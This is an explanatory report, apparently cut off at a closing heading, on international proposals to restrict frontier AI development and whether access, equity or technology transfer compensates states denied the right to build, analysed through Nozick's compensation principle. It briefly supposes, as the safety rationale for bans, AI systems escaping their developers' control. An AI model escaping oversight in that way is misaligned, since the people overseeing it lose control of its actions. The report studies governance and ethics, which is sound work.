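# Whether shared access to AI benefits compensates for being denied the right to build

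## What would be exchanged, and who would give up the right to build?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop most of them. Several writers on AI governance have proposed international agreements under which a few states, or a single joint project, would keep building such systems while the remaining states refrained, willingly or not. They argue that this would be safer because fewer builders would mean less of a race and fewer places where a dangerous system could escape control or be obtained by people who would misuse it. The states that refrained would receive something in return, such as use of the systems, a share of the revenue or some of the technology. The proposals draw partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which combined a ban on new nuclear-armed states with a promise of help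 with civil nuclear power.

Under an agreement that restricts frontier AI, some states would give up the right to build, meaning a state's freedom, for itself and its firms, to develop frontier AI, whether or not it can now afford to. This report calls a state that keeps this right a building state and one that loses it a restricted state. The benefit package is whatever the restricted state gets in return, and the moral question is whether it makes up for the loss. Whether the risks are grave enough to warrant any such ban is a separate dispute. Without some safety purpose, the ban would be little better than a cartel, so the question of compensation presupposes that it has one.

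### What building takes, and who can do it

Developers produce a frontier model through a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips work for months on a single calculation. They also need skilled people, data and considerable know-how. A state has development capacity if it commands enough of these resources to build frontier AI without another state's permission.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as its predecessor GPT-2, and thought another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips,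 cost $200 billion in hardware alone and draw nine gigawatts of power. That hardware cost is more than most countries produce in a year. According to Belfield, the largest nuclear power plants generate five gigawatts.

The United States has 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 and China has about 10%, including chips it makes itself, according to an October 2026 entry in *Geopolitics of AI*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. All other countries share the remaining fifth or less. The American share is rising, and was 78% for the first half of 2026 alone, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

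Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. China has a larger share of AI chips by number, about 18%, but many of them are weaker models. The 5% figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these are equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip, which would be roughly a third of all China's computing power. The world total was around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

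The chip industry is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield compares the chip supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each internationally controlled good has between 6 and 59. Most states therefore cannot currently use their right to build, and a handful of governments acting together could take it away fairly easily.

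### Too poor, cut off, or forbidden

Most states have no frontier model of their own because they cannot afford one. Paraguay, for example, is free to train one but lacks the chips, money and engineers.

Other states have the money but cannot buy the chips. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to hold back China, and several allies have since joined in. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a later American rule sorted the whole world into three groups: a small set of close allies who faced almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, that could receive no American chips, and a large middle category. Before the rule came into force, the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal it. Export controls, whatever their scope, do not change the target's legal freedom to build. China cannot buy Nvidia's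 best chips, but it has not promised to refrain from building. It gets what it can from Huawei, although Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

An agreement that forbids a state to build AI would bind it even if it grew rich, acquired the chips or found a far cheaper way to train models. Paraguay would give up a possibility that may never have come to much. Some other states would lose out immediately. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) counted companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates among those pursuing frontier capabilities at the start of 2025. The benefit package is supposed to compensate states for this prohibition, not for poverty or an export ban.

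In practice the conditions overlap, because most proposals for a ban would use export controls to enforce it. A restricted state may have accepted the ban in a treaty, or it may have signed nothing and the signatories may still enforce the ban against it.

### What a state could get in return

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three ways of spreading the benefits of AI internationally. A country with advanced AI can share development resources, which include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. It could, for example, allot computing time to a partner country's researchers. It can also share access to finished systems, for instance by letting a foreign health ministry query a model over the internet at a reduced price. Or it can share the financial proceeds, say by giving other states equity in AI companies.

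Dennis and colleagues, who were not writing mainly about bans, say a government might share benefits to speed up growth in poorer countries, to help those countries towards technological self-determination, or to serve its own foreign policy, which includes offers conditional on the recipient following safety rules. A ban changes how the three forms of sharing compare, because a restricted state would need development resources in order to build. Building states will therefore want to hand over few of these resources, or only in forms that are useless for a large training run, such as chips set aside for running models, computing time below a legal limit, or courses for engineers. Yet Dennis and colleagues connect self-determination with obtaining resources, and self-determination is what the ban most directly frustrates. Money and access are safer to give, but they are less like what the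 restricted state gave up.

Access also covers two different arrangements. A model that users reach over the internet stays on the supplier's machines, and the supplier can alter or withdraw it. With an open model, the recipient downloads the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and can then run and adapt it without asking anyone. Providing an open model is a form of technology transfer, which means passing on equipment, know-how or models that the recipient can run or adapt itself. Dennis and colleagues list both arrangements under access, which is reasonable for their purposes, but a state that worries about depending on a supplier will care a great deal which one it gets.

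### What the proposals forbid and offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies and open to most states willing to abide by it. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards and share the benefits widely, especially among members in the Global South. They would also use export controls and other tools to prevent non-members from developing, acquiring or even using high-risk models except on conditions the members set. Their leverage comes from the supply chain, where O'Keefe puts the contribution of the United States and its allies at more than 90% of the value. The possible benefits include subsidised access to deployed models, help in tailoring them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient states to take the lead in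 deciding which benefits would be attractive, but warns against a package so generous that a state could break the agreement and keep the chips and the weights.

O'Keefe describes the benefits as compensation for the costs of regulation and non-proliferation. Members that take the benefits may still build if they meet the safety standards, while non-members may not build high-risk systems and are promised nothing under the agreement. The benefits therefore would not compensate any state for an outright ban unless some members also agreed not to build, which is not among the commitments O'Keefe lists. Many poorer members, such as Paraguay, would lack the means to build anyway, but the agreement would not forbid them to.

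Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also uses chip exports to encourage compliance, and it describes the mechanism more precisely. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safeguards for frontier training and monitor whether states comply. Participating states would allow exports of state-of-the-art AI chips in large quantities only to compliant states. These chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, and all others would stay on sale. A state could not get round the rule by stockpiling, because each generation of chips is out of date within years or even months. A compliant state would mainly gain access to the chips, although the agency would also promote access and benefit-sharing.

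Belfield concedes that critics may accuse the scheme of creating an unfair divide between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has long faced the same complaint. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely to resent the restrictions. A fair reply is that exclusion depends on conduct, and a state that comes into compliance can have its case reconsidered. But Belfield also proposes that a partnership of the United States, its allies and their companies should carry out the frontier training runs and eventually absorb the remaining projects. If that happened, a compliant state outside the partnership might own the chips and still have no frontier project of its own, which would make the reply much weaker.

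A draft treaty in *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, comes closest to a pure form of the exchange. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could pay to join. No member could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, about fifty times the compute used for GPT-4, without the project's approval.

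Countries that do not join would count as non-members in good standing if they stayed below the same limit and did not attack members. They would receive part of the profits, the chance to buy access to whatever models the project chose to release, trade in AI-developed products, a commitment that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. They would not get influence over the project's decisions or the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft reserves for members. The project would decide which countries are in good standing and exclude those that are not from all AI-related trade.

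The equity deserves a closer look, because it is the most definite payment in any of these proposals. The draft sets aside 10% of the project for countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half by population. If N countries qualify, and a country has a fraction p of their combined population, its holding is

5%/N + 5% × p.

If 190 countries qualified, one with a hundredth of the population, around 80 million people, would hold about 0.026% plus 0.05%, or a little under 0.08%. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, that country would receive about $760 million, or between nine and ten dollars per person. Profits from real AGI might be many times larger, but the draft gives no estimate. The United States would hold 52% and could settle every ordinary decision alone. The other founders would hold 15% between them, and the remaining 23% would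 be for sale.

Every country in this scheme, including the United States, gives up the right to build alone, but some own and direct the one project that may build, while others receive a dividend from it. Forethought says the dividend is mainly meant to keep outsiders from stealing model weights or racing, and mentions fairness as a further advantage. The arrangement would be provisional, with a definitive one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The note is explicitly unfinished, and its author has become more hesitant about the idea since first writing it.

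In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose restrictions on every state. They want to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded it. The draft also prohibits research that would lead to superintelligence by other routes. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about half a million dollars, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft offers hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses,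 with economic sanctions as a fallback.

Under this agreement, no state could build. Each country would give up the right to build in exchange for every other country doing the same, so the benefits are an inducement to join rather than compensation for standing aside while others go ahead. The agreement would still be unequal in some respects. An Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China would govern it, and the countries whose firms own the best existing models would keep that advantage because those models would stay in use. But the two tiers that make compensation pressing arise only where some states may build and others may not. Forethought's scheme plainly has them, O'Keefe's has them between members and outsiders, and Belfield's has them for as long as a state fails the test.

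### Offers so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally offered or accepted this exchange, though governments have discussed parts of it. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The reported purpose was better cyber defence against rivals such as China, not restraint in building. The same month, Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reported that China was offering free AI to developing countries and calling for a global cooperation body.

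American policy advice has come closer to the reasoning behind such a trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) urged the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. Recipient countries would get the benefits without a ban on building, in the hope that they would not want to build.

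The agreements that governments and companies reached in late 2026 cover other subjects. The United States and eight partners agreed in November to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. In the White House accord of September, six American companies made voluntary safety commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. That accord places no duty on any foreign state. Scher and colleagues want Washington and Beijing to lead a halt jointly, but within days of the September accord President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

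## Is compensation owed to a state that is forbidden to build?

The best-known argument that a ban can create a duty to compensate comes from the libertarian Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he set out to show that a minimal state, which only enforces contracts and protects people against force, theft and fraud, could arise without violating anyone's rights. Such a state stops people from enforcing their own rights by unreliable methods, even though some of them would never have punished an innocent person. To justify this, Nozick argued in chapter 4 that people may forbid an activity that only might harm them if they compensate those they stop for certain disadvantages the ban creates. A ban on building frontier AI has the same structure, since the state it stops might have built a system that hurt nobody.

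### From a dangerous driver to a principle

People who may be injured by an activity could permit it and make whoever causes an injury pay afterwards, permit it and make the person doing it pay everyone exposed to the risk, or forbid it. Nozick thinks permitting the activity with payment is often better, but this fails when the person could not pay for the damage, because others are left with the losses, and payment does little for anyone who is killed. If frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, as a safety ban presupposes, no developer and few governments could pay for the worst outcomes, so the case for allowing prohibition is strong.

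However, the kind of danger matters as well as its probability. Nozick considers a country that is about to use a weapon that may not work. The intended victim may act in self-defence even if the weapon will probably fail. But it may not attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might one day attack, even if the chance of harm is the same. In the first case, the harm could occur without any further decision, while in the second it depends on a wrong decision the neighbour has not yet made.

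An AI system that escapes its developer's control can do harm without anyone choosing it, so a ban meant to prevent such accidents can qualify under Nozick's rule. A ban meant to stop a rival from becoming powerful cannot, even with compensation. Theft of a model by people who would misuse it is harder to place, because the wrong decision would be theirs and not the developer's. On the first version of his rule, Nozick would leave people free to publish the plans of a bank's alarm system.

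Nozick's example of a legitimate ban that might call for compensation is forbidding a person with epilepsy to drive in a society built around the car. This person might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance which drivers will be harmless. The ban makes others safer and leaves this person paying for taxis, so it seems fair that those who gain the safety should cover the extra expense.

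Yet nobody thinks we must compensate a man whom we stop from playing Russian roulette on us, or a manufacturer whom we stop from using a cheap but dangerous process. Nozick first tries to exclude these cases by limiting compensation to important activities that almost everyone engages in. But almost any activity fits some such description, since Russian roulette is a dangerous way of having fun. He therefore compares people's position under the ban with what he calls the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses the most profitable process but has other good ones is worse off than before, but not disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. Someone who loses the only available way of earning a living is disadvantaged in this narrower sense, and it is for such disadvantages that those who impose the ban must compensate.

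On the first version, a restricted state would get nothing, because hardly any state builds frontier AI. On the second, the answer depends largely on how much people come to rely on AI. The driving ban hurts the driver because the society depends on cars. Similarly, if hospitals, schools and firms nearly everywhere come to depend on frontier AI, a country without it will fall below the normal situation. That country will lack the use of AI, which access can provide without the right to build, just as taxis give the driver transport without restoring the licence. Nozick's principle thus leads fairly directly to access as the form of compensation, and he explicitly allows compensation in kind.

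He also subtracts what the activity would have cost. The driver would have paid for a car, insurance and fuel, so the others owe only the extra cost of taxis. They owe nothing to a person who can buy the substitute without being disadvantaged. By the same reasoning, a rich restricted state such as France might have no claim beyond the chance to buy AI access at a price it could comfortably afford, while a poor one would have a claim to a subsidy.

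### Why the payment may be small

Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which leaves people no worse off in their own judgment, from market compensation, the price they would have negotiated beforehand. He also describes compensation for disadvantage, which covers only losses that leave people below the normal situation. Suppose a state would agree not to build for $10 billion, and the states seeking the ban would pay up to $50 billion for the extra safety. Full compensation is $10 billion, and market compensation could be anywhere between $10 billion and $50 billion. If $6 billion of the $10 billion is lost profit that would have put the state above the normal situation, compensation for disadvantage is only $4 billion.

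He would usually object to such low payments, because if I may take your goods and pay you just enough to leave you no worse off, I get the entire gain from the trade. He thinks a ban on dangerous activity is different because buying someone's restraint is not normally a productive exchange. Buying bread leaves me better off than if the baker had nothing to do with me. But if I pay a blackmailer or a protection racket, I get only what I would have had if they did not exist, and I would lose nothing if everyone knew such deals were impossible.

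The seller's motive matters too. A neighbour who plans an ugly building only to be paid not to build it provides no service. But if the neighbour really wants the building and has a right to it, agreeing not to build means giving something up. Nozick therefore holds that an author who has uncovered someone's secret may charge for leaving it out of a book, but only enough to cover the lost royalties, even if the subject would pay more.

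In *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, Handfield distinguishes three cases. If the buyer benefits from having the seller to trade with, market compensation is due. If the buyer does not benefit but the seller has some independent reason for the activity, compensation covers only the seller's disadvantage. If the seller threatens the activity purely to be paid for stopping, nothing is due. A government that announced a frontier AI programme solely to sell its cancellation would therefore be owed nothing, while one that wanted AI for its hospitals and firms would be owed compensation for disadvantage only.

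Handfield also argues that disadvantage must be measured objectively. Someone who loves hunting down wrongdoers gets ordinary police protection in exchange for giving it up, but no extra compensation for the lost thrill. By the same reasoning, losing the pride of having its own model would not count as a disadvantage to a nation, however deeply its people felt it. It is much less clear whether the loss of self-government can be excluded in the same way.

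But building states would probably not qualify for the low rate. Nozick applies it where those who impose the ban gain nothing except a lower risk of having their rights violated. Three years after the book appeared, Rabinowitz asked in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* what they would owe if they also gained something else, such as new industry that prefers to settle where private justice is illegal. He thought the theory must then require extra compensation for the restricted people, but he could find no indication of how much.

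States allowed to build would gain customers and lose competitors. A foreign company that sells a better model violates nobody's rights, so removing it from the market does not make anyone safer. The usual objection to letting one side keep everything applies to this part of the gain. A profit share, such as the one Forethought proposes for outsiders, makes more sense as a way to divide these commercial gains than as payment for not doing something dangerous.

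### When those who forbid continue to build

People who take away an epileptic's licence are entitled to keep driving because they are safer drivers. States that build AI while forbidding others to do so would similarly need to be safer builders, and it is not obvious that they are. They would train the most capable systems, which are presumably the ones the ban is about, but they might also have better security and more experience. Either way, this justification depends on how safely a state builds, so a state that matched the builders' safety would have to be allowed to build too.

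Nozick accepts a corresponding limit on the private protection agency that grows into his minimal state. The agency may stop only those who use unreliable or unfair procedures. He admits that it will judge its own procedures favourably and that, as the strongest agency, it alone can act on its judgement with impunity. He does not think its strength gives it a right that others lack. An alliance that controls the chip supply would be in much the same position.

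Perhaps, though, each project would be tolerably safe and the danger would come from having too many. In such cases, Nozick denies that any person or group may choose who continues. The people involved could agree on a lottery for a limited number of permits, which he suggests the winners might be allowed to sell. If states did that, the United States and China might have to buy permits at a market price from whichever countries won them. So restricted states have a larger claim to compensation if the problem is the number of builders than if it is their own carelessness. But Nozick also thinks that the lottery could not bind a state that refused to join, and a ban that outsiders could ignore would not be much use.

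Rabinowitz regards this as a defect in the theory. Suppose one person owns several factories that together endanger a town. The town may make the owner reduce the danger or close them. If the owner instead sells each factory to a different person, and no single factory is dangerous enough to prohibit, the town loses that power even though the air is just as bad. Since people generally both create risks and bear them, Rabinowitz wants public rules for everyone instead of treating each risk as a private matter between two parties. He also wants principles for deciding who may write and enforce those rules. That seems right for AI too, where the worry is largely about total risk. It also means that a payment set by the building states alone would leave out part of what fairness requires.

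Restricted states would still be exposed to the builders' systems, so they could have two claims, one for the ban and another for the risk that the builders continue to impose on them. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, explains why money may not settle the second. A payment that leaves me no worse off does not show that I agreed to the risk, and inferring my consent from my preferences takes away my chance to decide. She cites the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that such compensation is merely a price for pursuing one's own ends. A benefit package calculated to offset the ban would not answer this complaint.

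Nozick's principle also allows a community too poor to pay full compensation for disadvantage to restrain dangerous people, provided it gives them enough to leave itself about as badly off as they are. Rabinowitz points out that very poor people could then close a rich man's dangerous factory and pay him nothing. Applied to states, the principle would let Paraguay forbid the United States to build frontier AI, without paying it anything, if the danger were serious enough. Nobody proposes that, presumably because Paraguay could not enforce it. Rabinowitz suggests that an acceptable solution should settle such conflicts impartially, not according to the parties' relative power. A ban that states with many chips impose on states with few, and never the reverse, seems clearly to fail that standard.

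Nozick conceded that his principle was fuzzy and claimed only that something like it would be adequate. Its harshness towards the factory owner is also defensible, since it is hard to see why anyone should have a right to profits made by endangering neighbours. But that defence would apply equally to an American AI company.

### People and states

Nozick deliberately wrote about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he bases rights on the fact that people are separate, each with their own life and aims. He denies that there is any social entity whose good could justify sacrificing one of them, and holds that an association has only the rights its members give it. On this view, a state can suffer a disadvantage only in the sense that people in it do.

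It follows that money a government keeps for itself compensates nobody, and that one package may suit some citizens and not others. Cheap access to a medical model helps patients, but not the engineers whose company has to close. Nozick would probably not compensate those engineers, because most of them could earn a good living elsewhere. He would at least want their case considered separately, which governments negotiating a treaty would not normally do.

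Nozick's "normal situation" is also ambiguous. Rabinowitz wondered whether it meant the average in a person's own society, and whether it would fall if many poor people moved in. The difficulty is greater between countries. A ban on building would hardly disadvantage a Paraguayan today by the standard of what is normal in Paraguay, but many Paraguayans are already below what is normal in richer countries. Nozick does not explain what is owed to people who start below the normal level and take a risk to catch up.

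Rabinowitz considers a case in which some very poor people collect donations and open a factory that can lift them out of poverty only if it uses a dangerous process. On his reading, neighbours who want to stop them must pay enough to end their disadvantage, which would be so expensive that the neighbours would almost certainly put up with the danger. If building AI were really a poor country's way out of poverty, the compensation owed for a ban would be similarly large, far above the equivalent of a taxi fare.

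Nozick reasons about countries when he discusses pre-emptive attack, so one might reply that the argument does not need such strict individualism. But an attack threatens more or less everyone in a country, whereas under a ban on building some citizens lose, some gain from cheap access and some notice nothing. Nozick gives no method for adding up these gains and losses, so anyone who applies the principle to states has to find one elsewhere.

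### No payment for not endangering others

Many people will object that if building frontier AI is too dangerous, a ban takes away nothing a state was entitled to, so no compensation is owed. We do not pay drunk drivers to stay at home, for example. Nozick states this objection as a dilemma: either you have a right to forbid the activity and need not compensate anyone, or you have no such right and should stop forbidding it. He answers that you may have a right to forbid it only on condition that you provide compensation.

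This shows that the position is consistent, but not that it is true. In its support, he describes two opposing forces. The danger counts in favour of no payment, the chance that the person would have done no harm counts in favour of full payment, and compensation for disadvantage is where the two balance. Rabinowitz complains, with reason, that he never defends the principle beyond this, and its plausibility therefore depends on the examples.

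The examples support a distinction between the drunk driver, who chose to be dangerous, and the person with epilepsy, who did not and is disadvantaged for everyone else's benefit. A government that rejects all safeguards resembles the drunk driver and has no good claim to compensation. A government that would take every reasonable precaution, and falls under the ban only because it started late, is much more like the person with epilepsy.

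A second difficulty for those who would pay nothing is that their view also applies to the states that build. If training frontier systems wrongfully endangers others, the builders should stop too, and nobody would owe them compensation. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose comes close to this. But if careful training is acceptable, a careful state that is forbidden to train has lost the freedom to do something permissible. Refusing compensation is therefore much harder to justify when two or three states are exempt than when the ban binds everyone.

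Requiring compensation also has a practical advantage. Nozick observes that if people value the added safety less than the disadvantages they would have to compensate for, they will not pay and the ban will not go ahead. States that had to pay for a ban would have less reason to exaggerate the danger to get rid of competitors, but this works only if someone can make them pay.

### Nothing to lose?

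Even a reader who accepts the principle may doubt that it applies to most countries. Paraguay, for example, cannot afford to build a frontier model, so a ban might take nothing from it.

The cost figures partly support this doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the cost of leading-edge AI work multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, it would be 32 to 525 times as high after five years. An economy growing by 5% a year would be only 28% larger, so even at the slowest rate the cost as a share of national income would be 25 times as high. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little existing capability cannot train models at the leaders' pace, though they can still control how they run and deploy the models they use.

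The growth estimate appears to go back to research from 2024, and costs cannot multiply at this rate indefinitely because even the richest companies will eventually run short of money. If the leaders slow down, others can catch up. The legal limit is also distinct from the frontier, contrary to the objection. Forethought's limit on training runs is a fixed number of operations, however far the frontier moves. As chips improve, a run of that size becomes cheaper, and the limit starts to bind states that are nowhere near it now.

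A state that could not build AI alone might still build it with others. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that small and middle powers pool their capability by region, and a ban could prevent that too. The premise that a state could not build anyway is also false for the few states, such as France, whose companies have already pursued frontier capabilities.

The rest lose an option, which is the freedom to do something later if it turns out to be worthwhile. A project with an equal chance of gaining or losing $30 billion is worth nothing on average. But a state that can wait to find out which it will be, and build only in the good case, has an option worth $15 billion. An option cannot be worth less than zero, because its holder can choose not to use it. Greater uncertainty generally makes it more valuable.

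For a state that will probably never build, a rough estimate of the value today is

p × G / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where p is the chance that building becomes worthwhile, G is what the state would then gain, t is the number of years until that happens and r is the annual discount rate. With a 5% chance of gaining $20 billion in fifteen years' time, and a discount rate of 5%, the result is about $480 million. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. They do show how a state that is very unlikely to build can still lose something worth paying for.

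G is what the state would gain from building beyond what it could get from suppliers, so the option to build is worth more the less reliable those suppliers are. Good open models reduce the option's value. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. They judge the gap to be real but narrowing. A state has less need to train its own model if the ban lets it download and adapt open models like this one and developers keep releasing them.

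An option can also be valuable as a threat, since others may pay its holder not to use it. Nozick excludes this value from the compensation owed for a ban. The exclusion is reasonable when the threat is to do something dangerous, but less reasonable when a state could have used the possibility of safely building its own system to negotiate a better price from a supplier.

Building states could pay every restricted state a small sum now for the chance it has lost, or wait and pay larger sums to those that would have become able to build. Waiting directs the money to the states that actually lose from the ban, but someone would have to judge what each state would have built without the ban, and there would be less evidence for that the longer the ban lasted.

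## Which benefits count as payment, and which are owed anyway?

Benefits that a building state already owes to people in a restricted state cannot also compensate them for the ban. Suppose a man owes his neighbour $500 and then backs his car into the neighbour's fence, doing another $500 worth of damage. If he hands over $500, he has either repaid the loan or paid for the fence, and he still owes the other $500. Similarly, if people in a restricted state already have a claim to some of the benefits of AI, providing those benefits settles that claim, and only benefits beyond them compensate for the ban. So the more the building states already owe the rest of the world, the less any given package compensates for the ban, which is awkward for anyone who favours generous sharing.

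Governments have disagreed in climate policy about which money counts as additional. In 2009 rich countries set a target of $100 billion a year to help developing countries cut emissions and cope with climate change, and countries agreed in the UN negotiations that climate finance should be "new and additional". According to Eco-Business' *UK ‘double counting’ £500m of aid for war-torn countries as climate finance*, most people take this to mean extra money on top of existing foreign aid. Carbon Brief's *Rich countries met $100bn climate-finance goal by ‘relabelling existing aid’* reported that donors nevertheless counted money they were already giving. According to Carbon Brief's *COP29*, India's finance ministry counted only money that had left funds it deemed new and additional, and its total was 26 times smaller than the OECD's. Negotiators have never agreed on a definition of "new and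 additional". An AI agreement that promised "benefits" without saying what they were additional to would invite the same dispute.

### Five arguments for a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technology. They mean benefits that actually reach people, through the technology itself or the money it earns, not just a chance to benefit. By advanced technology they mean technology that transforms many areas of life and can do enormous good. They expect AI to qualify but allow that it might not.

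They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think people probably have that right too. They also don't argue that everyone may build it. A government could therefore accept their argument and still support banning others from building it, provided the builders shared the proceeds.

One of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments starts from human rights. People have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education, and technology is sometimes the only way to provide them, as medicines are in an epidemic, or the best feasible way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary in this sense for most purposes. On one common view, the duty to provide these goods falls first on each country's own government and passes to others only when that government fails. The entitlement also ends once people have what they need, so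 this argument would entitle a poor country to a good deal and France to very little.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to beneficence, the duty to do good. If developers can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, it would be wrong not to. This claim has no upper limit and does not depend on anyone being destitute. But frontier AI is expensive. They answer that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, but acknowledge that on some moral views the absolute size of a sacrifice always matters. Their case would be stronger if they separated the cost of training a model, which is huge, from the much smaller cost of letting more people use an existing one.

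Another argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. It is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, and those who have been lucky should do something about it. One objection is that they could send money instead of sharing technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that access to technology has a large effect on people's opportunities and that the money is not arriving. They have less to say to those who, like Nozick, deny that anyone has a duty to remedy bad luck that nobody caused. They admit that defenders of the argument may simply have to maintain their position.

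Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from the "global tree of knowledge" is more specific to how AI is made. Developers rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded science and data from the public internet, as well as on the work of miners, teachers and taxpayers. People who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. Nozick objected that people owe nothing for benefits that simply come their way, but AI companies actively gathered public knowledge on an industrial scale and trained commercial systems on it. It is harder to show that everyone has contributed, including small children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that since nobody can work out who contributed what, the practical course is to make sure that everyone benefits. They add that a strictly universal claim may need the further premise that humanity owns the earth's raw materials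 in common. Unlike the argument from human rights, the tree of knowledge argument plainly covers the French, whose scientists and taxpayers have contributed a great deal.

Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to the world economy, whose rules people cannot escape and which leaves many of them hungry. Some trade rules shelter industries in rich countries, for example, and whoever rules a country is allowed to sell off its natural resources. They argue that those who profit from such rules, or have the power to correct their effects, should help to put things right, and that sharing technology is one way to do so. They think the present economy falls short of even modest standards of justice between countries, though philosophers disagree about how much such justice requires. If they are right, a state that builds AI and shares it for this reason is already making amends for one wrong, and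 could hardly count the sharing as payment for the ban as well.

None of these arguments is meant to be decisive alone, and some are narrower than the conclusion. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the arguments together show that in a world like ours "something significant is owed to all". They do not say how much. That matters little for their purposes, but without an amount nobody can say how much of a benefit package goes beyond what is owed and so counts as payment.

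It is also unclear who owes what to whom. On one view they discuss, each government or company has some discretion over how to carry out its duties to help. The United States might then owe the world's poor a fair contribution without owing Paraguay any particular sum. If it gave Paraguay far more than a fair contribution required, it could reasonably count the excess as payment.

### The human right to science

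The claim to a share also has some basis in law. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and a later treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, contains a similar right. According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), states should share the benefits and applications of science internationally, "with due incentives and regulations", and particularly with developing countries. The duty is strongest where the benefits are closely tied to other rights, such as health. On this reading, help with a system that diagnoses tuberculosis would be poor compensation for a ban on building, because the builders should offer that help anyway.

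The UN Committee rejects a rigid division between scientists who produce science and a public that may only enjoy the results. The English text of the Declaration refers to sharing in scientific advancement, while the French, Spanish and Russian texts refer to participating in it, and the Committee holds that the right includes both. Governments may limit the right only by law and for the general welfare. They must choose the least restrictive measure that would work, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits. Limits on the content of research need an especially strong justification.

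A ceiling on very large training runs might well pass this test, since it would leave most AI research alone. A ban on whole lines of research, which Scher and colleagues want, would be less likely to pass. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further than the Committee and infers that nations, as well as individuals, should have equal opportunities to take part in developing AI. It also warns against creating new human rights too freely, and says that these rights are not unconditional and that the harm AI may do must be taken into account. If nations do have such a claim, access alone would give them less than they are owed, even before compensation is considered.

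The legal argument deserves only limited weight. The Committee's comments interpret the treaty but are not binding. The argument is weakest against the United States, which has the most to share but has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

### What inventors may keep

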